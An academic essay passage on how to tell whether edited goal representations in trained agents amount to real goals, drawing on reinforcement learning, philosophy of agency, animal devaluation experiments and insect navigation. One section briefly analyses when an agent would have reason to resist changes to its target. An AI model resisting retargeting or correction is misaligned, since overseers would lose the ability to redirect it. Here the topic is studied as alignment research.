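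In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for the current input, and the system's output has no effect on the input that comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and a new situation, and that situation depends partly on what the system just did. To do well, the system has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can earn more later. Q-learning, one of Butlin's examples, does this by estimating the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each situation s. After every step it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

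R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation.

Suppose all the value estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards its target. An agent opens a door, which earns nothing, and then takes some food, which earns 10 and ends the episode. The value of taking the food rises to 5. The next time the agent opens the door, the error for that action is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25. Opening the door has gained value only because it leads to the food. With enough repetition its value approaches 9, and the agent will prefer it to an action that earns 1 immediately and leads to no later reward.

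Butlin requires this sensitivity to the effects of outputs for agency and for having goals. On this account, a system is an agent if it produces some outputs selectively as a result of learning, and if the process behind them uses information about how outputs affect later inputs to obtain more of some kind of feedback over a whole episode. The maze-solving network qualifies because of its training, and it still qualifies when its weights are frozen because its outputs still result from that process. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, do not count most frozen policies as agents.

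Butlin accepts that a network trained by supervised learning to copy every move of a reinforcement-learning agent would not be an agent, because its training was never sensitive to what its moves led to. If the copy ended up with the same weights as the original, editing the same activation would redirect both networks in the same way, but on his view only the original would have a goal. If Butlin is right, no edit can show by itself that a system has a goal, because his condition concerns how the network was trained, which can't be read off the present structure that an edit reveals.

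Butlin defends the claim that two identical networks could differ in this way by arguing that theories based only on a system's present reasoning have trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. Neither network does much reasoning before it produces an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons. His argument works best for identifying the standard by which an action succeeds or fails. Knowing an edited network's history does not help us predict what it will do if we already know all its weights.

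We may not be able to identify the goal from the agent's training history either. The maze-solving agent's training was sensitive to later reward, as Butlin requires, but that alone does not show whether the agent acquired the goal of reaching the cheese, reaching the corner, or both.

Butlin attributes goals to whole systems and functions to their parts. On his account, channel 55 could have the function of guiding the agent to the cheese, but the goal would belong to the network. He says his account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Dung disagrees. He thinks such a system has goal-directed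 control, but that acting for reasons also requires beliefs and perhaps an ability to reflect on those reasons and revise them.

Desire may require more than a goal state. In the abstract of his chapter *Desire in AI*, Butlin notes that many AI systems arguably pursue goals, and that they learn in ways similar to those associated with desire in humans and animals. The chapter considers arguments for and against attributing desires to these systems. In earlier work, Butlin distinguished desires from basic drives such as hunger. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that many philosophers confuse goal states with affective desires, which are closely tied to pleasure and displeasure. If Carruthers is right, an edited variable could meet every condition for a goal state without supporting the claim that the system wants something.

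### Unity and stability

A system could contain many internal targets that keep interfering with one another. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that this matters to whether the system is an agent. Instrumentalists about representation attribute goals from patterns in behaviour, so they can do so only when the behaviour is fairly coherent. Realists instead look for actual internal representations and the calculations that use them, and they could find several that conflict.

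Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants food and her friends' respect. If she kept changing how much each mattered to her, she would undo with one action what she had achieved with another. So he proposes that realists also require some unity of purpose. This unity comes in degrees, and systems become more like agents as their means of keeping goals consistent become more sophisticated.

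An edited goal vector is evidence of the realist kind, so Shea's requirement applies to it. An experimenter could edit the vector to mark two target squares on opposite sides of an agent. If the agent weighed the two targets consistently, it would go to one. Otherwise it might step left and then right and reach neither, even though each edit would have worked alone. A network without memory could pass this test if each step towards a target made that target more attractive.

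Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for a related kind of stability in language models. Their crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find some support in coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. But they note that the user's prompt sets the agent's goal, that each session starts without memory of the last, and that several stages of training may leave competing dispositions instead of a coherent set of desires.

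The first of these points seems weak on its own, since people also take on goals that others give them. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that an instance playing chess has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the different outputs.

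Editing a goal vector would change different things under the two replies. Suppose researchers found an activation pattern that represented winning the chess game and replaced it with one for losing. If each session is a separate agent, the edit would change that agent's goal, but if the model's goal is always to please the user, the edit would change only its means of doing so. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive and leave open whether language models have enduring goals.

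Butlin distinguishes between language models by how they were trained. A model that has only learned to predict the next word in existing text is not an agent, because its outputs during training never affected its later inputs. That reason would not apply to a model that had also learned, over many steps, from the results of its own actions.

### A search with a replaceable target

The internal search process that Wentworth hoped for would take its goal as an input, as a thermostat does, but would have much more powerful machinery. His proposal to "retarget the search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, also assumes that the system has internal concepts researchers can identify. They would find its concept of what they want it to aim for and set that concept as the search's target. The system's internal objective would then be the one they had chosen, although they would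 still have to choose well.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the target may not be the only part of a search that is specific to the goal. He and Wentworth discussed A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A* next explores the position n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of getting to n and h(n) is a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost of reaching the target. If an experimenter changes the target but not the heuristic, the algorithm will check for the new target while still exploring in the direction of the old one. In a small maze it will get there eventually. In a problem too large to explore completely, it may not.

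Wentworth replied that a system can generate its heuristics. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the remaining distance from a position (x, y) to a target (x*, y*) is the length of a straight line:

h = √[(x − x*)² + (y − y*)²].

The formula contains the target's coordinates, so changing the target changes the heuristic automatically. He also argued that heuristics tend to depend on the environment much more than on the goal.

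Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole system is a search for a single objective. Training would probably give it heuristics suited only to that objective, so most of its competence would be unsuited to a new target. In the second, the system repeatedly calls a general search procedure to solve subproblems. Wentworth had this design in mind, and explained that he would retarget only the outermost call, leaving the system free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure, but still expected real systems to rely more on knowledge tuned to their training and less on search.

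Whether trained networks contain such a search is an empirical question, but the exchange also bears on what a goal is. If the heuristics are specific to the old goal, then the target variable holds only part of that goal and the rest is spread through the system. Overwriting the variable would change the target but leave heuristics suited to the old one. If the heuristics adjust to the new target, there is a much stronger case for calling the variable the goal, because everything else reorganises around it.

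Even if a system searched perfectly for ways to reach a represented target, not everyone would agree that the target was its goal. Butlin holds that a planner using a model supplied by its programmers is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. Shah objected that, in the second design, some other part of the system must be deciding what to give the search procedure. Overwriting the target replaces that part's choice but may leave its priorities unchanged.

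### Conditional and unconditional preferences

A deflationist can accept that a target variable controls a search and still deny that the system has a goal of its own. In *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, porby distinguishes two kinds of preference. A system has an unconditional preference if it favours some states of the outside world whatever its input, and a conditional preference if it acts as though it favours them only when its input sets it up to do so. A "goal agnostic" system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. Porby also requires that a random sample of its behaviour be very unlikely to show it pursuing an outcome with dangerous capability and in a way that people could not correct.

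To show why the second requirement matters, porby imagines a machine with a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preference about the world, but it is still unsafe. A more useful case is a language model that predicts text. With the right prompt it can play chess well, and we can usefully describe the simulated player as having preferences about the board. The model itself has no such preferences, because with a different prompt it would produce something else.

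We can apply the same distinction to a policy π(a | s, g). The agent behaves as if it prefers the top-left square when g is fixed there, but it has no preference for any square when g is left open. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 °C keeps the room at 20 °C, but the device itself has no preferred temperature. The deflationist concludes that retargeting gives the system a new instruction and reveals nothing that it cared about before. This goes further than porby, who says that a goal agnostic system is not simply an optimiser with a replaceable goal.

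The distinction matters because it affects whether an agent has a reason to resist changes to its target. An agent with an unconditional preference for the top-left square would have a reason to prevent such a change, since the change would make it less likely to end up there. If the agent favours that square only while g specifies it, its preferences need not give it a reason to protect the current value of g. Redirecting an agent once gives no evidence about whether it would resist being redirected.

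Removing the target altogether is more informative. When Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from a maze, the agent still headed for the top-right corner. This was the closest thing to a standing preference that the experiments found, though it was not strictly unconditional because it still depended on the image of the maze. The researchers could edit the network's representation of the cheese's location more precisely than any other part, and that representation also depended most directly on the input.

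Human goals also depend on circumstances, which is a problem for the deflationist. People seek food when they are hungry and look for an umbrella when it rains, and we still think they have goals. A defender of the goal reading can also argue that the policy has an unconditional preference for going to whichever square g specifies, since it does this for every value of g. The deflationist can reply that almost any function would then have a preference. AlexNet, for example, always outputs the category that its activations indicate. To distinguish the policy from AlexNet, the defender has to appeal to something beyond the dependence on g, such as feedback, learning or search.

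### The variable, the machinery or the standing value

The remaining disagreement is about where in the system to locate the goal. Suppose an agent is heading for cheese at square X, and an experimenter overwrites its target with square Y. We can describe the result in three ways:

- The goal is the variable, so the agent now has a different goal. This is the natural description if the variable is a reference signal or the input to a general search.
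- The goal belongs to the machinery that uses the variable. The edit has changed what the machinery is aiming at, but whether it was pursuing a goal depends on how it works or, for Butlin, how it was trained.
- The goal is a standing value that sets the variable, such as getting cheese. The agent's goal has not changed, and the edit has given it a false belief about how to achieve it.

All three descriptions fit the agent's walk to Y, and they can all be true if "goal" refers to a different part of the system in each. Powers's theory allows this, because in his hierarchy the output of a higher control loop sets the reference signal of a lower one. Heading for Y could then be the goal of the lower loop and a means to the goal of the higher one.

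The descriptions imply different behavior when the agent reaches Y and finds nothing there. If its goal was only to reach Y, it has succeeded. If its goal was to get the cheese, it should start looking somewhere else, provided the experimenter has stopped overwriting the target.

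## Tests that separate pursuing an outcome from responding to a signal

If an agent reaches an edited target and finds nothing there, what it does next is evidence about what the edit changed. Psychologists have long used tests of this kind on animals. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to produce it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a rule they proposed in 1990. The rule is that we should explain an animal's action by its mental states only if experiments show that the action depends on a desire for an outcome and on a belief that the action causes that outcome (an instrumental belief).

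Each half of the rule has its own test. An animal that acts from a desire should act less once the outcome loses its value, and an animal that acts from an instrumental belief should change its behaviour once the action stops causing the outcome. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* uses the same two criteria to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, in which a cue triggers a response regardless of its current outcome. It also explains that researchers turned from mazes to levers because an animal may approach a place simply by associating it with reward, regardless of what its movements cause. The same doubt applies to the maze-solving network, since all it does is move around.

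### Making the outcome worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, let hungry rats earn one food by pressing a lever and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

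The lever had to be empty during the test, because if food had still arrived, the rats could have learned afresh that pressing led to something unpleasant. Without food, the aversion could reduce pressing only through the rats' memory of which food the lever had produced. The control rats had an equally strong aversion to a food, which rules out a general loss of appetite. According to *Investigating habits*, devaluation reduces the action in animals that have not been trained far beyond learning the task.

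A negative result is harder to interpret, because the animal may not know that the outcome has lost its value. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty, expecting this to change how much they want a sugar solution. Rats adjust their pressing only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they go on pressing as before, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the pressing is not goal-directed.

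Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found that devaluing an outcome can affect one step of a sequence without affecting another. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Immediately afterwards, they gave one group a drug that causes illness. They gave another group the same drug six hours later, too late to devalue the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats drugged immediately did less of the second action than the other group but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also did less of the first action. The value of an outcome therefore seems to influence nearby and distant actions through different processes.

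The same difficulty is greater with a neural network. If its weights are frozen and it has no memory, it can't learn from experience that an outcome has become worthless. The experimenter has to supply that information through the network's input, by training it further, or by editing a variable that represents value.

### Changing what the action does

Researchers can test for an instrumental belief by giving an animal the reward whether or not it acts. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, the animal then performs the action less often. An omission schedule goes further by making the action prevent the reward.

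Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks in a straight runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 chicks and half as far for the other 20. At the nearest starting position, the cup was 7.6 cm away. A chick that walked 1 cm towards it from there would widen the gap to 8.6 cm in the first condition and narrow it to 7.1 cm in the second. In the first condition, the chick could reach the food only by walking 7.6 cm away from it and letting the cup catch up.

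The chicks had 100 one-minute trials over ten days. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, the chicks succeeded on 35% of trials if only the cup moved and 22% if all the visible surroundings moved with it. The other chicks succeeded on 99% and 94% in the same two conditions. On the last day Hershberger also gave every chick ten trials with the cup standing still. The chicks that had done badly succeeded on 97% to 100% of these, so they were hungry and could walk to a cup that stood still. When only the cup moved, they at first learned to walk away from it, towards a piece of shiny tape that marked where the cup would meet them, but later they began to turn round too early and chase the cup. When all the surroundings moved, half of the chicks never managed four successes in a row, even from the nearest starting position.

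Allen and Bekoff, who criticized Heyes and Dickinson, suggested that succeeding on about 30% of trials might be enough to keep a chick believing that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply with data from a pigeon on an omission schedule. The pigeon had learned that a visual signal predicted food, and it pecked at the signal. Once pecking cancelled the food, the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died away. The food then returned, and the pigeon started pecking again. This cycle happened twice over 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have taught it that it didn't need to peck. Instead, getting food that way started it pecking again, which makes sense if the signal attracts pecks whenever it predicts food.

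Hershberger, however, thinks a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and its muscles automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. Doubling the cup's movement makes this correction increase the difference, which triggers more of the same correction. On this reading, the chick has a target in the sense of a reference signal and can switch to another, such as the tape, but it doesn't choose the movements that take it there. The omission test is therefore evidence about whether an animal knows what its actions do, and a chick could fail it while still having a goal in the cybernetic sense.

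One chick in the moving surroundings did much better than the rest of its group, failing on only 6 of its last 60 trials. In that condition, the tape was fixed above the cup. The chick held its head high, sidestepped until it was level with the tape, then lowered its head to eat. Whenever it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup away like the others.

Chicks can evidently pass an obstacle test even though they fail an omission test. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) report that chicks can find their way round a barrier when it hides most of what is behind it and the goal is far away. They also warn that when the goal is a group of cagemates, the sight and sound of the group might guide a chick round the barrier without the chick working out a route.

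### A devaluation test for language-model agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how researchers could run outcome devaluation on a language-model agent to study compulsive behaviour, which might come from weak knowledge of what an action earns or from an overly strong habit. The researchers would use rewards to train two identical copies of the agent to respond to certain cues, one briefly and the other at length. They would then either set the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The final test would give no feedback, for the same reason that Adams and Dickinson withheld the food.

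Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text about habits, so it might produce the expected pattern because familiar text continues that way. Schulz and Scheuber propose asking unrelated models to forecast the result, and also describing the training in words to a copy that has not gone through it. If the forecasts are right or the untrained copy behaves the same way, the behaviour doesn't show that rewards built anything beyond what a description would produce. They put more weight on an internal intervention, in which researchers silence the pathway from cue to response and test whether the agent becomes sensitive to devaluation. This test requires an agent in which researchers can distinguish habits from goal-directed control.

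Schulz and Scheuber did not run this experiment. The closest result they cite is a text-based choice task in which GPT-3, an early large language model, showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. That result is relevant to the belief criterion, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 would stop once an outcome had lost its value. They also audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce a comparable state. Only three compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals, and none of those was about habits.

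### Two formal definitions

The belief criterion has a formal counterpart in *Discovering Agents*, where Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

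pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice changed so that p fell to 0.25, these two figures would swap, and the mouse should choose left. They would also swap if q fell to 0.1. These changes correspond roughly to the two criteria of Heyes and Dickinson, since p determines what the action does and q determines which position is worth reaching.

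The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can take into account when forming its policy from changes that occur after the policy is fixed, and only the first kind can reveal an agent. Overwriting an activation in a frozen network is the second kind, because it gives the variable a new value during one run without changing how the network uses that value. Under this definition, retargeting alone cannot show that a system is an agent.

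Kenton and colleagues also propose a test of what an agent values for its own sake. Researchers would make the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position and let the mouse learn this. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. A similar test could separate an agent that aims to be at a marked square from one that goes there to get something.

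MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given outcome than by guessing at random. They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success at that utility, they construct the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible about the system. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is then

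MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π′(d | o) − log(1/n))].

Here d is a decision among n options, o is what the system observes, and π′ is one of the most-random policies. The sum runs over the decisions, E averages over what the real policy π does, and the maximum selects the π′ that predicts best.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns a probability of 0.8 to "towards", and its average score, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the MEG. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

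For agents that take an instruction as input, MacDermott and colleagues say that the outcome must include the instruction. Suppose a mouse always goes to whichever side a variable g marks, and g marks each side half the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants to be on the left predicts its choices no better than chance, so MEG is 0. Under the hypothesis that it wants to be on the side g marks, MEG is 0.69. This fits the deflationist's claim that a retargetable policy has no preference for any particular place, but it also gives the defender of goals a precise sense in which the policy is directed at something.

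MEG measures only how a system behaves in the situations it normally meets, so a stored table and a planner that make the same moves there get the same score. A mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because both are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use might separate true goals from those that merely happen to predict behaviour.

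Rajcic and Søgaard object to such measures with the example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves. Wandering at random would also get it to the black hole, so nobody could tell whether the mouse was trying to reach it. If we model the mouse as unable to affect the outcome, MEG is zero. That seems right for a measure of evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG, but it means a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

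### Three programs on a grid

A small example shows what each test adds to the evidence from a successful edit. Three programs each control an agent on a 5×5 grid, where (2,3) means the second column and third row. Each agent starts at (1,3), and an experimenter overwrites each program's target with (5,3).

- The stored-route program looks up a complete list of moves for its start and target, then carries them out. Unlike the 625-entry table described earlier, it doesn't look anything up again on the way.
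- The stepper moves to an open neighbouring square only if that square is closer to the target, counting columns plus rows. Otherwise it stays put.
- The planner uses breadth-first search. It marks every square it could reach in one move, then every square it could reach in two, and so on until it reaches the target. It takes the first step of the route it has found and searches again after each move.

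| Change | Stored route | Stepper | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target edited to (5,3) in an open grid | Arrives in 4 moves | Arrives in 4 moves | Arrives in 4 moves |
| Same edit, but someone moves the agent from (2,3) to (2,5) after its first move | Ends at (5,5) | Arrives in 5 more moves | Arrives in 5 more moves |
| Same edit, with a wall at (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4) | Stops at (2,3) | Stops at (2,3) | Arrives in 8 moves |
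| Same edit, but the target is now worthless | Goes there | Goes there | Goes there |

All three programs retarget perfectly in the open grid. When the agent is moved, only the stored route fails, because it still makes the three moves to the right on its list, now from the wrong row. The wall stops the stepper as well. At (2,3), the stepper is three squares from the target, but the wall blocks the square ahead and moving up or down would increase the distance to four. The planner goes around one end of the wall.

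The position of the wall matters, because a stepper that starts at (1,5) and prefers horizontal moves would pass above the same wall and reach the target. To detect a stepper, an experimenter has to place the obstacle so that reaching the target requires first moving away from the target, as it did for the chicks.

The planner would also fail Hershberger's test. If someone swapped the left and right controls, it would keep pressing "right" and stay against the left edge, because its search relies on a built-in record of what each move does. If it could update that record, it would press "left" four times and arrive. A stepper that could update the same record would also arrive, so knowing what one's actions do is a separate ability from planning a route.

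The planner goes to the worthless target because it represents the target only as a square and has no representation of worth. It would need another component to assign values to squares and choose the target accordingly.

An agent could pass a devaluation test and still try to take a blocked route. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called the successor representation, which stores how much time an agent can expect to spend in each future state and combines these predictions with the current rewards. An agent using this method can change its choices immediately when a square loses its reward, but if a wall blocks a route, its stored predictions are out of date and it has to learn them again.

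### Testing the edited target itself

We can read the code of these programs, but in a trained network neither an edit nor a test is enough on its own. An edit in an open grid would succeed with any of the three programs. A network that gets around a new wall to reach real cheese is flexible, but its route-finding may not use the variable the experimenter identified. Researchers therefore need to run each test with the edit in place and compare the result with the same test on an ordinary target.

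If the network detours around a wall to reach real cheese but gets stuck behind the same wall when it heads for an edited target, the edit has influenced its moves without giving its route-finding a target. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) describes how this could happen in animals and people. The thought of a goal can call to mind an action that achieved it before, without the animal or person considering what the action would do now. An edited vector that worked this way would seem to set a goal until the old action stopped working. If the network reaches both targets by sensible detours, that is good evidence that the vector feeds into its route-finding.

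Combining the edit with devaluation can show where the edited variable fits in the agent's decision process. Suppose the planner has an evaluator that stores a value for every square and sets the target to the most valuable one. If (5,3) loses its value, the evaluator will choose another square. But if the experimenter then changes the target back to (5,3), the planner will still go there. The agent would seem indifferent to value, but only because the edit bypassed the evaluator. The experimenter can check whether the unedited agent avoids (5,3) after it loses its value. If it does, the edited variable is probably a target that the agent chooses for its value, and the value is stored elsewhere.

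Neuroscientists already combine interventions and tests in this way. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, researchers inhibited cells in pathways between the cortex and the thalamus. They then tested whether the same rats were sensitive to the value of the outcome and to the link between action and outcome.

To test persistence, the experimenter would have to apply the edit only once and then disturb the agent. The maze experiments renewed the edit at every step.

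### The planner is a function too

A deflationist can reply that the planner also just responds to its input. Its move depends on its position s, the target g and the map m, so we can write its policy as π(a | s, g, m). A table with about 21 billion entries, one for each pair of squares in each possible layout of walls, could list every move. An agent that looked up its moves in this table would go round every wall and pass every behavioural test the planner passes.

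All of this is true, but it doesn't count against the planner in particular, because we could also describe a rat that stops pressing a lever for devalued food as a function from inputs to outputs. A system can compute a function and pursue an outcome at the same time, and the tests are meant to find out which function it computes. At (2,3), the planner moves right if the grid is open and up or down if the wall is there, and in each case it stays on a route to the target. The wall also changes what the stepper does, but only by making it stand still.

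A network the size of the maze-solver can't store 21 billion separate answers. The realistic alternatives to planning are general shortcuts like the stepper's, so experimenters should include at least some layouts in which the likely shortcuts fail.

The rejoinder is stronger against the wanting claim than against the selection claim. A planner that passes the wall test supports the selection claim, because it chooses actions according to whether they lead to the target. But it would walk to a worthless square as readily as to any other, so it is hard to see what "wanting" would add to the description. Adding an evaluator would make the planner more like the rats, though a deflationist could still call the stored values one more input.

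Heyes and Dickinson don't think any single experiment can settle whether an animal is pursuing an outcome, since it may fail a test only because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. But they insist that anyone who attributes real beliefs and desires should be able to say what evidence would count against doing so. Otherwise we could also use beliefs and desires to explain why sunflowers turn towards the light. Defenders of the goal reading can meet this demand by naming the tests that an edited target must pass. It seems fair to ask defenders of the conditioning reading what evidence would count against theirs. If no result could show that a system was pursuing an outcome, the conditioning reading would fit every network, and we would learn nothing about this one by applying it.

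## Edited goal signals in an artificial navigator and in the fly brain

Researchers who edit a variable in a maze-solving network have to work out afterwards how the rest of the network uses it. They already know where the goal signal enters the computation in two other systems: an artificial agent whose designers wired the signal in, and the brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, where neuroscientists have mapped the connections between the neurons involved. In both cases, experimenters replaced the signal and the system headed somewhere else.

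### An agent that stores the location of its goal

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues built a navigating agent to test a theory about grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. The spacing differs from cell to cell. According to the theory, the brain can work out the direction and distance to a remembered place by comparing these cells' current activity with their activity at that place.

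A corridor of 15 squares, numbered 0 to 14, shows how this could work. Suppose one group of cells repeats its activity every three squares and another every five, so each group indicates only the remainder when the position is divided by its spacing. Square 4 has remainders 1 and 4, and a goal on square 11 has remainders 2 and 1. The differences are 1 for the first group and −3 for the second, which is the same as 2 in a cycle of five. From square 4, the only move within the corridor that matches both differences is seven squares forward, which takes the animal to the goal.

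The agent's "grid network" learned to track the agent's position from its speed and turning, with occasional visual corrections. About a fifth of the units in one of the network's layers came to behave like grid cells, and the researchers call this layer's activity the "grid code". A second network, the policy network, chose the agent's actions based on the camera image, the last reward, the last action, the current grid code and a "goal grid code", which was a copy of the grid code from the agent's last arrival at the goal. The goal grid code was all zeros until the agent first reached the goal in an episode. The goal vector was therefore an input by design, like g in π(a | s, g), so the researchers didn't have to search for it.

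In the basic task, the agent moved around a square arena 2.5 metres across with an unmarked goal. Each time it reached the goal, it earned ten points and was moved to a random place, then had to find its way back. It typically explored until it found the goal, then returned by direct routes for the rest of the 90-second episode. After training, the researchers froze the weights and let the agent reach the goal six times. They then replaced the stored code with one recorded at a random place the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, though the goal was not there.

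Banino and colleagues compare the agent's circling with the behavior of rodents that learn to swim to a hidden platform and keep searching the same spot after someone removes it. But the rodents have to remember the place, whereas the agent kept receiving the fake code while it circled. During training, the agent had also been moved elsewhere every time it reached a goal, so it had no practice at arriving and finding nothing. The circling therefore doesn't show whether the agent was looking for a reward or only staying close to the coded place.

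Banino and colleagues also trained a version of the agent without the goal code. It averaged 123.2 points per episode, far below the full agent's 289 and not much above the 112.1 of A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning agent with no grid network. The policy network had a memory and could in principle have learned to remember the goal's location, but this version evidently didn't learn to do so nearly as well.

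Damaging part of the code had a milder effect. An agent trained to cope with missing parts of the code scored 126.1 when the researchers silenced the quarter of the code's units that most resembled grid cells, and 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter. The grid-like units seem to carry more of the useful information about the goal, though not all of it.

### Shortcuts and changing doors

Banino and colleagues also tested whether the agent could change its route. They compared it with A3C and with a "place-cell agent", which received codes modelled on place cells, neurons that each fire around a particular place. One code was for the agent's current location and another for the goal's, so this agent also had a goal vector as an input.

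| Test | Grid-cell agent | Place-cell agent | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rooms, same layout throughout an episode | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 |
| Several rooms with changing doors | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 |
| Sunburst maze with new shortcuts | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 |

In the second test, doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal, so the best route kept changing. The grid-cell agent reached the goal about 28 times per episode, the place-cell agent nine times and A3C five times. A professional game player who had practised for ten episodes reached it about 24 times (a score of 240.5, at ten points an arrival). The grid-cell agent scored 18% lower than in the test with a fixed layout, and the other two agents scored about 65% lower.

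The sunburst maze is based on one that the psychologist Edward Tolman used with rats. Five parallel corridors ran between the start and the goal. Only one was open until the agent had reached the goal once, and then all five opened. The grid-cell agent usually took one of the more direct corridors, although its weights were frozen and it had trained in a different maze. In another maze, the researchers kept the shortest corridors closed at both ends throughout training, so the agents could not see inside them. When these corridors opened, the grid-cell agent used them, while the place-cell agent kept to its old route.

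The designers copied the goal code into the policy network, so the agent's output clearly depended on a represented input. Yet the agent changed its route when the doors changed. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a system can't pursue a target flexibly if its goal signal is only an input.

The place-cell agent is also evidence against inferring flexibility from the input alone. It received an accurate code for the goal's location but coped much less well with changes to the route than the grid-cell agent did. The difference must lie in the format of the codes and in what each policy network learned to do with them. Banino and colleagues could decode the distance and direction to the goal more accurately from the grid-cell agent's policy network than from the place-cell agent's. When they could decode these more accurately, the agent also tended to head for the goal more accurately,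 but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

However, the researchers used fake codes only in the square arena, which had no inner walls, and ran the shortcut tests with genuine codes. All three programs in the earlier grid example reached an edited target when nothing was in the way. The multi-room mazes also marked the goal with a visible object, so the agent could have approached it by sight once it came into view.

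To connect the two results, someone would have to supply a fake code in the maze with changing doors and see whether the agent found its way round closed doors to an empty spot. Banino and colleagues say that the agent combines navigation by direction and distance with a separate strategy for avoiding barriers. Both strategies would probably work with a fake code, but tests in an open arena can't show whether they do.

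### How a fly turns towards a goal

Researchers can trace much of the fly's calculation from one group of neurons to the next, whereas the policy network's calculations were hidden in its trained weights. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, glued flies to a holder above a small ball that turned as they walked. A blue bar on a surrounding screen moved as the fly turned, so it behaved like a distant landmark such as the sun. A hungry, warm fly will often keep to a seemingly arbitrary direction relative to the bar for hundreds of body lengths.

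Three groups of neurons in the central complex, a navigation centre in the insect brain, do most of the work:

- EPG neurons act as a compass. At any moment a cluster of them is especially active, and this "bump" of activity shifts from neuron to neuron as the fly turns.
- FC2 neurons have a similar bump, and its position corresponds to the direction the fly is trying to keep, its goal angle.
- PFL3 neurons receive both signals. Each sends its output to the left or right side of the brain, where it affects neurons that control turning.

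Heading and goal are both directions in the outside world, like north or east, but the legs need a command to turn left or right. Mussells Pires and colleagues model how the PFL3 neurons make this conversion. The firing rate of each one is

r = f(cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀)).

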